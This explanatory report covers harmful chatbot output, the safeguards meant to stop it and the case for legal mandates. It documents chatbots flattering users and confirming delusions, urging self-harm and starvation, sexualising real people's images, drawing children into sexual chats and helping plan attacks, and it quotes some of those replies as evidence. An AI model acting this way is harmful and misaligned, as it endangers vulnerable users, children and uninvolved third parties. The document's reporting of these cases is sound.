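# Harmful content from AI chatbots: why it occurs, what damage it does, and whether safeguards should be required by law

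## How chatbots are built and restrained

A chatbot holds open-ended conversations using a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Copilot (Microsoft) and Claude (Anthropic) are general-purpose chatbots, which people use for anything from homework to legal letters. Companies also sell companion chatbots, such as Replika, as friends, partners or confidants. Developers train these products to avoid harmful replies, but chatbots have still insulted users, encouraged self-harm, confirmed delusions, sexualised children, given dangerous advice and stated falsehoods as fact.

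Some people want the law to require safeguards, some would rather let injured people sue, and others would leave the matter to developers and users. Sixteen American states had passed laws on chatbots by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). The commission sees little point in separate rules for companion chatbots, because they run on the same kind of model as general-purpose chatbots and people confide in both.

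### Who uses them

About half of American adults use chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, and daily use was 24% (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Daily use was 31% among adults under 30, 34% among those aged 30 to 49, 19% among those aged 50 to 64 and 7% among those 65 and older, according to Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026).

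Most of this use is for looking things up or getting through tasks at work. The Next Web (2026) reported from the same data that 10% of adults, or roughly one in five users, used a chatbot for emotional support, and 4% used one for companionship. JCOTS gives 14% for the two together, which looks like a simple sum and, if so, would count anyone who does both twice. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

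Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), based on a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from late September to early October 2025, found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Of the teenagers surveyed, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of the parents said that their teenager used chatbots, so some parents evidently do not know that their teenager uses them.

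Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents a newer survey that includes younger children. The children's nonprofit Common Sense Media published the results, from 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in October 2026. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one. The question differs from Pew's, so the increase from 64% to 77% is not a precise measure of a year's growth.

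### From predicted text to an assistant

Developers begin with an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the model reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the true next token, so a probability of one half brings a penalty of about 0.7 and one in a hundred a penalty of about 4.6. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over all the text. When the finished model writes, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Partly because of this randomness,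 even a model's developers cannot know in advance how it will answer a given message.

The penalty does not distinguish decent text from vile text, so predicting an insult correctly counts as much as predicting a recipe correctly. To predict an angry forum thread well, a model has to predict the anger too. JCOTS cites studies that found large quantities of abusive, sexually explicit and discriminatory material in popular training datasets.

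At this point the model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a base model into an assistant. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or earlier models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply receives a rating, and the software changes the weights so that highly rated replies become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

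The ratings come from several sources. In one common method, people read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts those choices. If d is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Once the reward model predicts well enough, it can rate far more replies than people could read. Other ratings come from automated checks on whether an answer is correct, or from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI combines signals for accuracy, helpfulness, safety, how much users like a reply, and how well it follows the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave.

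How heavily training weights each feedback signal matters as much as which signals it uses. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, and the resulting model flattered people and reinforced their anger and doubts. The company withdrew the model within days. This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests is called sycophancy.

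Safety training uses the same method for harmful requests, giving high ratings to replies that decline (refusals) or answer safely. Too much safety training causes over-refusal, where the model declines harmless questions. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, which can be a partial or general answer instead of a refusal. Both approaches change how likely the model is to give a particular reply but don't install a fixed rule, which is one reason operators add other safeguards around the model.

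### One message through the layers

The same chatbot answer could help one user and kill another. Suppose two people ask a chatbot to plan a drive to the coast tonight with no stops. One is a nurse who works nights and has slept all day. The other told the chatbot that afternoon that he had not slept for two nights and had discovered he no longer needed to. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user says he can drive around the clock because two sleepless nights have shown him that he is invincible. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might take this as play and, by showing curiosity, subtly reinforce it.

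Several safeguards apply to the man's message, and their order differs between products. The operator, meaning the company that makes the chatbot available to the public, has usually placed instructions ahead of the conversation, in a text called the system prompt. These instructions can set a personality, rule out whole subjects or tell the model how to handle distress. The operator can also change them quickly. When OpenAI wanted to make its model less flattering in April 2025, it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night, before fully returning to the older version, which took about 24 hours. Many operators build their products on another company's model. Anthropic advises such customers to screen users' messages before they reach Claude and to set up their own human review. How much a system prompt can prevent depends on what its writer foresaw, and few writers will have planned for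 a case like this one, in which a man who hasn't slept asks for help with a road trip.

Next, the product supplies the earlier conversation, sometimes with stored notes about the user. It does this with every message because a language model keeps nothing from one message to the next. This history is the first input that can distinguish the two drivers. If the man's remarks from the afternoon are in the same conversation, the model can connect them with his request and urge him to sleep. If he has opened a new chat, the model may receive the request without them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which a specially trained model writes short factual "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these for a limited time and consults them only for serious concerns. In May 2026 they covered suicide,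 self-harm and harm to others. A man who feels wonderful and wants to drive probably would not fit any of those categories.

Chatbot companies also use classifiers, which are separate models, often small, that score messages for a particular kind of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company runs several at once. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malicious software, for example, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from replying. Another classifier looks for talk of suicide or self-harm, including in fictional scenarios, and when it detects some, Anthropic shows the user a banner that points to a helpline. The company also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. A classifier that reads only a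 request for a route, without the rest of the conversation, will find no sign of harm in it.

Safety training then shapes the model's reply, though it does not always work. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and name a helpline, which is 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. A set procedure for detecting and responding to talk of suicide, self-harm or violence is called a crisis protocol. A further classifier can check the finished reply. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers flag as contrary to the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and people who have not logged in. This check can catch a harmful reply even when the user's message looked innocent, but it would miss a reply that also looks innocent, such as a polite itinerary with petrol stations marked.

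Some safeguards depend on the user's account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate mode for teenagers that the company launched in August 2026. The mode switches on automatically if users give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. It has stricter rules on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content, and the model should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations.

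All of this depends on age assurance, meaning methods of establishing a user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals used to estimate age: general topics of conversation, times of day when someone uses the product, patterns of use and the age of the account. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. OpenAI admits that the prediction is "not perfect". If the sleepless driver were 16 and the software had guessed right, the stricter rules on dangerous activities would apply to him.

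Human review comes last, usually after the chatbot has replied, so reviewers can more easily prevent another conversation, or sometimes an act of violence, than a harmful reply. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for further investigation, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

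If the man had written that he wanted to die, nearly all of these layers would have had something to act on. With the message he actually sent, they have to rely almost entirely on the history.

### What counts as toxic content

Researchers often use the word "toxic" narrowly. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, collects the definitions in use. Google's Jigsaw unit, for example, defines toxic language as rude or disrespectful remarks that tend to drive people out of a discussion. Other researchers include hostility expressed through sarcasm, euphemism or metaphor. Most of the work in the survey concerns slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label and measure, and tests for these would not flag the itinerary for the sleepless driver.

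The dispute over chatbots needs a broader definition of toxic content, so from here on the term means any chatbot output that abuses, endangers, sexually exploits or seriously misleads someone. Under this definition, people cannot always recognise toxic content from the words alone. A low toxicity score in a research paper may be weak evidence that a model is safe for a person in crisis.

It also matters whether the user was looking for the harmful output. Someone who wants abuse to send to a former partner, or instructions for a crime, may use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the safeguards. The sleepless man, who asked for a route, was not looking for anything dangerous. Neither is a user who receives an insult while asking for homework help, or false medical advice in answer to a sincere question. A suicidal person who asks about methods fits neither description well, because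 they are seeking the content but are also the one it would injure. A safeguard that treats the request purely as misuse will miss the need for help.

Developers have not always given malicious use and faults in a chatbot's own behavior equal attention. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although it also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had no launch test for sycophancy. After withdrawing its April update, it promised to add one and to hold up releases over problems with personality, deception or reliability.

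## The kinds of harmful output on record

Harmful chatbot replies fall into seven broad kinds. They differ in whom they hurt and in whether the user wanted the content, so a safeguard that works against one kind can be useless against another. For example, a chatbot can protect a woman by refusing a stranger's request to undress her in a photograph, but refusing wouldn't help a voter who would otherwise get the wrong registration deadline, because the question is harmless and the voter needs an answer.

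The evidence is uneven too. A transcript shows that a chatbot wrote something at least once, but not how often it does so, and an excerpt can leave out what the user wrote first. In a controlled test, researchers send many prompts and count the bad replies, which gives a rate only for the prompts and model version they used. A claim in a lawsuit is one side's account until a court examines it, and courts have examined very few. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, searched federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

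| Kind of output | Victim | Did the user ask for it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse and hate speech | The user, or a group | Abuse no, hate speech usually | Published transcript, controlled tests |
| Encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating | The user | Sometimes | Transcripts that a state quotes in a lawsuit |
| Confirmation of delusions | The user, sometimes others | Asked for an opinion | Full transcripts of a few cases |
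| Sexual content involving minors or real people | The child, or the person in the image | Images yes, chats with minors often no | Public posts, a large sample of images |
| Help with violence or other crime | Third parties | Usually | Controlled tests |
| Dangerous medical advice | The user | Asked for advice | Medical case report |
| False statements | The user, the person named, the public | No | Controlled tests, screenshots |

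### Abuse and hate speech

Chatbots have told users to "please die", as Oberoi recalls in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026). In the best-known case, in November 2024, Google's Gemini called a graduate student in Michigan a burden on society and asked him to die while he was using it for homework about the problems of older adults. The evidence is unusually good for a single incident because the whole conversation was public, so anyone could check that he had not provoked the reply, and Google admitted that the reply broke its rules.

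Hate speech against a group more often begins with a request for a racist joke or a piece of propaganda. But in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts, and some of the people it was replying to hadn't asked for anything hateful.

In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *AI Index*, a test of six models. Its researchers put anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist claims to the models in more than 25,000 conversations and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it recognised and rebutted them. Claude scored highest, with 80, and Grok lowest, with 21. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model wrote something hateful, since models also lost points for weak rebuttals. Readers who consider anti-Zionist claims distinct from antisemitic ones will also want to look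 at that part of the score separately. Still, the 59-point gap between products on sale at the same time suggests that developers have a good deal of control over this kind of output.

### Self-harm and disordered eating

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the service of encouraging suicide, self-injury and isolation, and of exposing minors to sexual content, violence and drugs. Coleman said that tens of thousands of Kentuckians used it, thousands of them under 18, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The conversations that much of the case relies on were redacted for nine months. One paragraph of the public version begins by alleging that several chatbots encouraged users to do something, but the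 rest of the sentence is redacted.

Coleman filed the full text on 7 October 2026, and his office gave it to Reuters. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, quotes three exchanges, all of which the state dates to 2025:

- A user felt low about their appearance. The chatbot called them "ugly as hell" and "a whale", and recommended that they starve themselves for a week or two to lose a quarter of their body weight.
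- A user said they were thinking of cutting themselves. The chatbot suggested trying other parts of the body for a stronger sensation and added, "It can help you feel more alive."
- In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help center about a chatbot that had turned aggressive. By this user's account it had written that it did not care, dismissed the user as a mentally ill kid, wished them luck in getting help and added, "You better throw yourself off the bridge."

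None of the users in these excerpts asks for encouragement. The second user's message, unlike the sleepless driver's request for a route, contains what a self-harm classifier is designed to detect, and a working crisis protocol should have caught it. The third exchange is weaker evidence of what the chatbot wrote because it comes from a user's email rather than a log. But if the email is genuine, someone told the company about the problem in the spring of 2025.

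Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI lets users design their own characters, so someone may have set one up to be cruel or been testing what it would do. The filing does not give every user's age, although Kentucky alleges that at least some were children. The excerpts also don't show whether anyone acted on the advice. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but it has said that it puts its users' safety first. Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, said it had no part in developing the products.

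Oberoi, who writes for the technology site Android Authority, tried Character.AI after the filing and could not get it to behave this way. That is mildly reassuring about the product in October 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2025 because the company changed the service in between. It stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 from 24 November 2025, and it added tools for users in crisis. Kentucky argues that children can still get in with a false birth date. It cites a December 2025 broadcast of the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, whose researchers signed up with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-prevention message to carry on chatting.

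Sometimes users seek out harmful content. The complaint describes a reporter who registered as a 16-year-old and talked to a "pro-anorexia" character, one of many such characters with tens of thousands of interactions. The character urged severe dieting and heavy daily exercise, as its creator had designed it to do.

OpenAI, the maker of the most popular chatbot, now faces similar claims. Eight states sued it in October 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on children, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Families had already sued over the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer (Character.AI) and Adam Raine (ChatGPT), and all of these claims remain allegations.

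### Delusions and medical advice

People who receive a false confirmation have usually asked a sincere question. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe in 2025 that he had made a great mathematical discovery, asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was. Journalists obtained his full transcript, so his case is far better documented than most. This kind of output mainly harms the user, though a user who acts on a delusion can also endanger others.

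Bad medical advice from a chatbot can quickly cause physical injury. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. Bromide poisoning can cause both paranoia and hallucinations.

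The doctors could establish the injury but never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with a remark that the context mattered but no specific health warning. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about cleaning products. Without the man's transcript, nobody can tell whether he asked an ambiguous question and received an answer to a different one, or whether the model told him outright to eat bromide. The Kentucky filing, by contrast, quotes the chatbot's words but leaves open what happened to the person who read them.

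Some chatbot characters also claim professional qualifications. Kentucky alleges that chatbots on Character.AI gave minors mental health advice while calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors. Users who believe these claims have less reason to check the advice.

### Sexual content involving real people and minors

In late December 2025, X, Musk's social network, made it easy for users to edit posted pictures with Grok. Many used it to sexualise photographs of women, replying to a picture with an instruction to put the woman in a bikini or remove her clothes. Grok posted the result publicly in the same thread. Reuters watched these requests for ten minutes on 2 January 2026 and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 of them.

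The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images on X over eleven days, of which some 23,000 appeared to depict children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced there in that period. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample. The group looked at the images but not the requests, so the 3 million will include some pictures of people who had agreed to them or who do not exist, though even a small fraction of that number would mean a great many victims.

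In these cases, the user asked for the image and the victim was someone else, who often had no account with the chatbot and no way to opt out. The evidence is also stronger than for most other kinds of harmful output, because Grok published its replies where anyone could count them.

Officials reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. These investigations do not in themselves establish that either company broke the law. X had first limited image generation in its threads to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office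 called insulting to victims. In mid-January the company said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The speed of that change suggests that the company could have set this limit before the launch.

With minors, the conversation itself can also be harmful, even if the child didn't start it. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* quotes a test from a filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy case. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old and talked to a character called Kai, who gave his age as 21. During a sexual exchange, the service's filter blocked a message. Kai then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, saying "no one can see us", although the conversation was already private. The filter evidently stopped that message but let the exchange continue, so this conversation would have counted as a success if the measure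 were blocked messages.

Kentucky's complaint reproduces sexual messages that several chatbot characters allegedly sent to Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who later died by suicide. According to the state's summary of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the chatbots started many of these exchanges. Company rules have sometimes allowed such conversations. Meta's internal guidelines at one time let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

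### Violence and other crime

Some users ask for harmful content, such as help with an attack, that endangers people outside the conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots for *Killer Apps*, which the Center published in March 2026. Testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and discussed attacks such as school shootings and bombings. They first made their state of mind clear, then asked practical questions about targets and weapons. Eight of the chatbots regularly helped. Claude and Snapchat's My AI were the exceptions, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of an attack.

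Many of the practical questions would have been harmless from somebody else, and a search engine could have answered some of them. The test therefore mainly measures whether a chatbot connects a request with what the user said a few messages earlier, as the sleepless driver's chatbot had to do. It does not show how much the answers would have added to a real attacker's abilities. A campaign group has an interest in alarming results, but two chatbots did much better on the same questions, so it is hard to blame the questions alone for the other chatbots' results.

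A chatbot can also bring up violence when the user hasn't asked for help with it. Michigan Public (2024) reported on a lawsuit against Character.AI whose plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged a teenager towards violence against his parents. He had been complaining about limits on his screen time and had asked for sympathy at most. Drugs come up in a similar way. Kentucky's complaint cites a character that imitated the American football player Travis Kelce and chatted with a teenage tester about using cocaine together. Evidence of this sort shows that such replies occur, but not how often.

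### False statements about people and elections

In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The crime and sentence were invented, but the reply correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The privacy organisation noyb published the reply in 2025 when it complained to Norway's data protection authority. Anyone else who asked about Holmen might have received a similar answer without his knowledge.

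Errors about voting can affect many more people. In the United States, registration deadlines, postal voting rules and polling places vary by state and even by county. An answer that gives the rules for the wrong year or state can make someone lose their vote, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out.

The largest test covered seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it before the November 2026 midterm elections. By late October, researchers had collected 151,872 answers to common voter questions in 63 races, according to Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The services gave inaccurate and outdated information about voting and the candidates. Accuracy varied substantially between services,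 and there were significant gaps between the English and Spanish answers.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a smaller study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, gives figures for each model. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They also asked five leading questions per state that contained false or misleading claims, for a total of 2,400 answers. The researchers wrote full answers from official sources beforehand, and seven analysts then graded the replies to the ordinary questions with the help of a language model.

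In English, 71% of the ordinary answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct on the main point but omitted something a voter would need, such as a step without which officials could reject the ballot. About 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. Every model did worse in Spanish, so the risk is greater for Spanish-speaking voters, who may already have fewer sources of information.

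OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions in English, so chance alone could move a score near 65% by about eight points in either direction. The order of the bottom four means little, but the gap between them and GPT-5.5 is too large to be chance. The researchers tested every model except Meta's through developer interfaces, which may lack the system prompts and election safeguards of the consumer products, so a voter using the website could get a different answer. But GPT-5.5 did well when tested this way, so using a developer interface does not by itself make a model inaccurate.

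The institute asked each question once, and it chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its figures probably overstate the error rate for the country as a whole. Both tests counted wrong answers, not lost votes. Some voters will have checked the date elsewhere, but nobody knows how many.

The models handled deliberate falsehoods better than routine facts about deadlines. None of the six endorsed the misleading claims in more than 4% of cases, although Muse Spark and Gemini responded vaguely to about a fifth of the claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. A chatbot can reject a well-known conspiracy theory because many people have written rebuttals of it, whereas a county's new deadline for postal ballots may appear on only one official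 page. NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which is the fairer standard for this kind of harm. Political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that traditional search was never neutral or wholly reliable either.

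## The case for requiring safeguards by law

Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. One of them, Matthew Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide at 16, alleges in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) that ChatGPT spent months coaching Adam towards suicide. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, told the senators that companies had designed chatbots "to keep children online at all costs", according to WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*.

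Many parents' groups now want mandates, which are legal duties to build in a safeguard, test it or report on it. A regulator can enforce a mandate before anyone has proved an injury. Common Sense Media, the research institute Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the American Psychological Association all support mandates of some kind. The staff of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) recommended them to the state's legislators in August 2026.

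### Six premises

These groups stress different points, but together they make an argument with six premises:

1. Users, and the parents of young users, cannot inspect a chatbot before they rely on it.
2. A company can earn more by keeping people engaged than by keeping them safe.
3. Some of the damage falls on people who never agreed to the risk.
4. The companies hold most of the evidence about what their chatbots do.
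5. Voluntary promises have not been enough to prevent serious harm.
6. Conclusive research will take years, and more people will suffer injuries in the meantime.

They conclude that legislators should require safeguards now and make companies share what they know.

A parent who tries out a chatbot for an evening learns little about how it will answer a lonely 14-year-old six months later. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) told senators on behalf of the American Psychological Association that many users wrongly assume someone has reviewed these products for safety. A mother who testified as "Jane Doe" said that her son had downloaded Character.AI from an app store that advertised it as "fun and safe" for ages 12 and up (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025). Adults who ask chatbots for help with their mental health face the same difficulty. The American Psychological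 Association (2025) warns that most of the products people use for this were never meant for treatment and have no regulatory approval.

The claim about revenue concerns features that prolong conversations. JCOTS lists several, including replies that end with a question or a teaser, rewards for logging in daily, and characters that express distress when the user tries to leave. Flattery can have the same effect. A legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), cites a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users nevertheless trusted the flattering models more and were more eager to use them again. A company therefore has a reason to keep the flattery, even if nobody there intends harm. But the incentive has limits. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model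 of April 2025 within days, and flat-fee subscribers cost the company more the longer they chat.

Chatbots harm some people who have never used one. The women whose photographs Grok sexualised could not have protected themselves by choosing a better product, and neither could Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer. Economists call such damage an external cost, and a company has little commercial reason to prevent it because the victims are not its customers. In most of the suicide and self-harm cases, however, the injured person was the user, so the argument for legal safeguards has to rest on what users could not have known and, for children, on their limited ability to consent. Mandates are harder to justify for adults who know the risks and still prefer a warm, agreeable chatbot.

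Companies have the chat logs, the complaints and the results of their internal tests, while outsiders have to run their own experiments. Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, writes in *Questions for the Record* (2025) that the platforms' terms of service leave independent safety testers unsure of their legal position. Products also change faster than researchers can study them, which JCOTS calls the pacing problem. Prinstein told the senators that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act", because decades of research on adolescents already show what the dangers are.

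The premises about inspection, revenue and evidence are factual, and better data could prove any of them wrong. The premise about promises is also factual once people agree on how much harm is too much, but they may not agree. Some victims never used the product, and the idea that this fact justifies government action is a value judgement, though one that few people would reject. The last premise combines a prediction that research will be slow with a judgement that legislators should care more about injuries they might have prevented than about the burden of a rule that turns out to be useless. JCOTS concedes that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, and it openly weighs the risk of doing nothing against the risk of "untested policy solutions".

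The argument also assumes that the required safeguards would prevent injuries at an acceptable cost. Someone could accept all six premises and still doubt this assumption.

### Meta's rules for chats with children

Meta's internal chatbot rules are a good test of whether voluntary promises are enough, because Reuters saw the rules themselves in August 2025. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters account, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's body, although not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent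 than white people.

Staff and contractors used these rules to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the models. If a chatbot flirted with a child within these limits, the company had approved that behaviour in writing, so it was not a training failure.

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were wrong and contradicted company policies, and he admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had pointed out and declined to release the new version. Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, complained that Meta had retracted the rules only after they came to light. The Office of Senator Markey, who is from the opposite party, made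 the same point.

Common Sense Media had been testing Meta's chatbot in the same period, using accounts that gave the user's age as 14. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Torney, 2025) reports that even when testers clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbot gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations. Meta said it had fixed the problems, but on 12 September, four days before the Senate hearing, testers were still getting harmful answers, including one that responded positively to a teenager's enthusiasm for laxatives. Torney told the senators that "minor tweaks or voluntary industry commitments" would not solve the problem.

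Meta went further in July 2026, when it began alerting parents who use its supervision tools if a teenager's conversation suggests a risk of suicide. A human reviewer checks the conversation before the alert is sent, ABC News reports in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services. By October parents could see which topics their children had asked the Meta AI app about, but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

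Meta can improve its products, but it made the first changes only under pressure from journalists and senators. This is strong evidence against relying on the company to act unprompted, but weaker evidence for mandates in particular, since publicity alone got the worst rule removed. However, publicity worked only because Reuters had seen the document, and outsiders cannot check what the revised rules permit because Meta has not released them.

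Meta may also be an unusually bad example. Torney said that other companies had made at least good-faith efforts, and that their safety teams usually reply when his organisation sends them its findings, whereas at Meta only the crisis communications staff did. Supporters of mandates can answer that a legal minimum matters most for the companies that would otherwise do least. JCOTS argues that because some companies have adopted safeguards by choice, a law could feasibly require them of every company.

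### The comparison with social media

"We cannot repeat the mistakes made with social media," Prinstein told the senators. JCOTS concludes from that history that voluntary commitments did little to reduce harm, that scientists could not supply answers in time, and that a shortage of public data delayed government action. Much of what the public knows about the platforms' safety came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. States began passing laws specifically about social media only in the last three years or so, and Congress has passed none.

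Even for social media, though, the evidence of harm is still disputed. A 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies found only a small negative correlation between young people's use of digital technology and their well-being, and most of the research was of low quality. If the average effect is that small, it is less obvious that governments waited too long. The review's author and colleagues later told the British government that the extreme harm to some children still justified action. This is probably the better argument for chatbot safeguards too, because a product that is harmless for most users can still need safeguards for the few it endangers.

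The history also partly supports relying on the courts instead. New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design in a California case. In August 2026 Meta reached an agreement with 51 attorneys general, which the company's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents as a way to support teenagers. Lawyers and prosecutors got these results without a federal mandate, but it took them many years.

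A chatbot company's own model generates the harmful content, whereas on social media another user usually writes it and the company's software affects who sees it. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that the law has not yet settled what follows from this difference, but that it is "clearly a different question" morally and technically. This difference arguably strengthens the case for requiring safeguards, since a company can restrain its own model without silencing its users.

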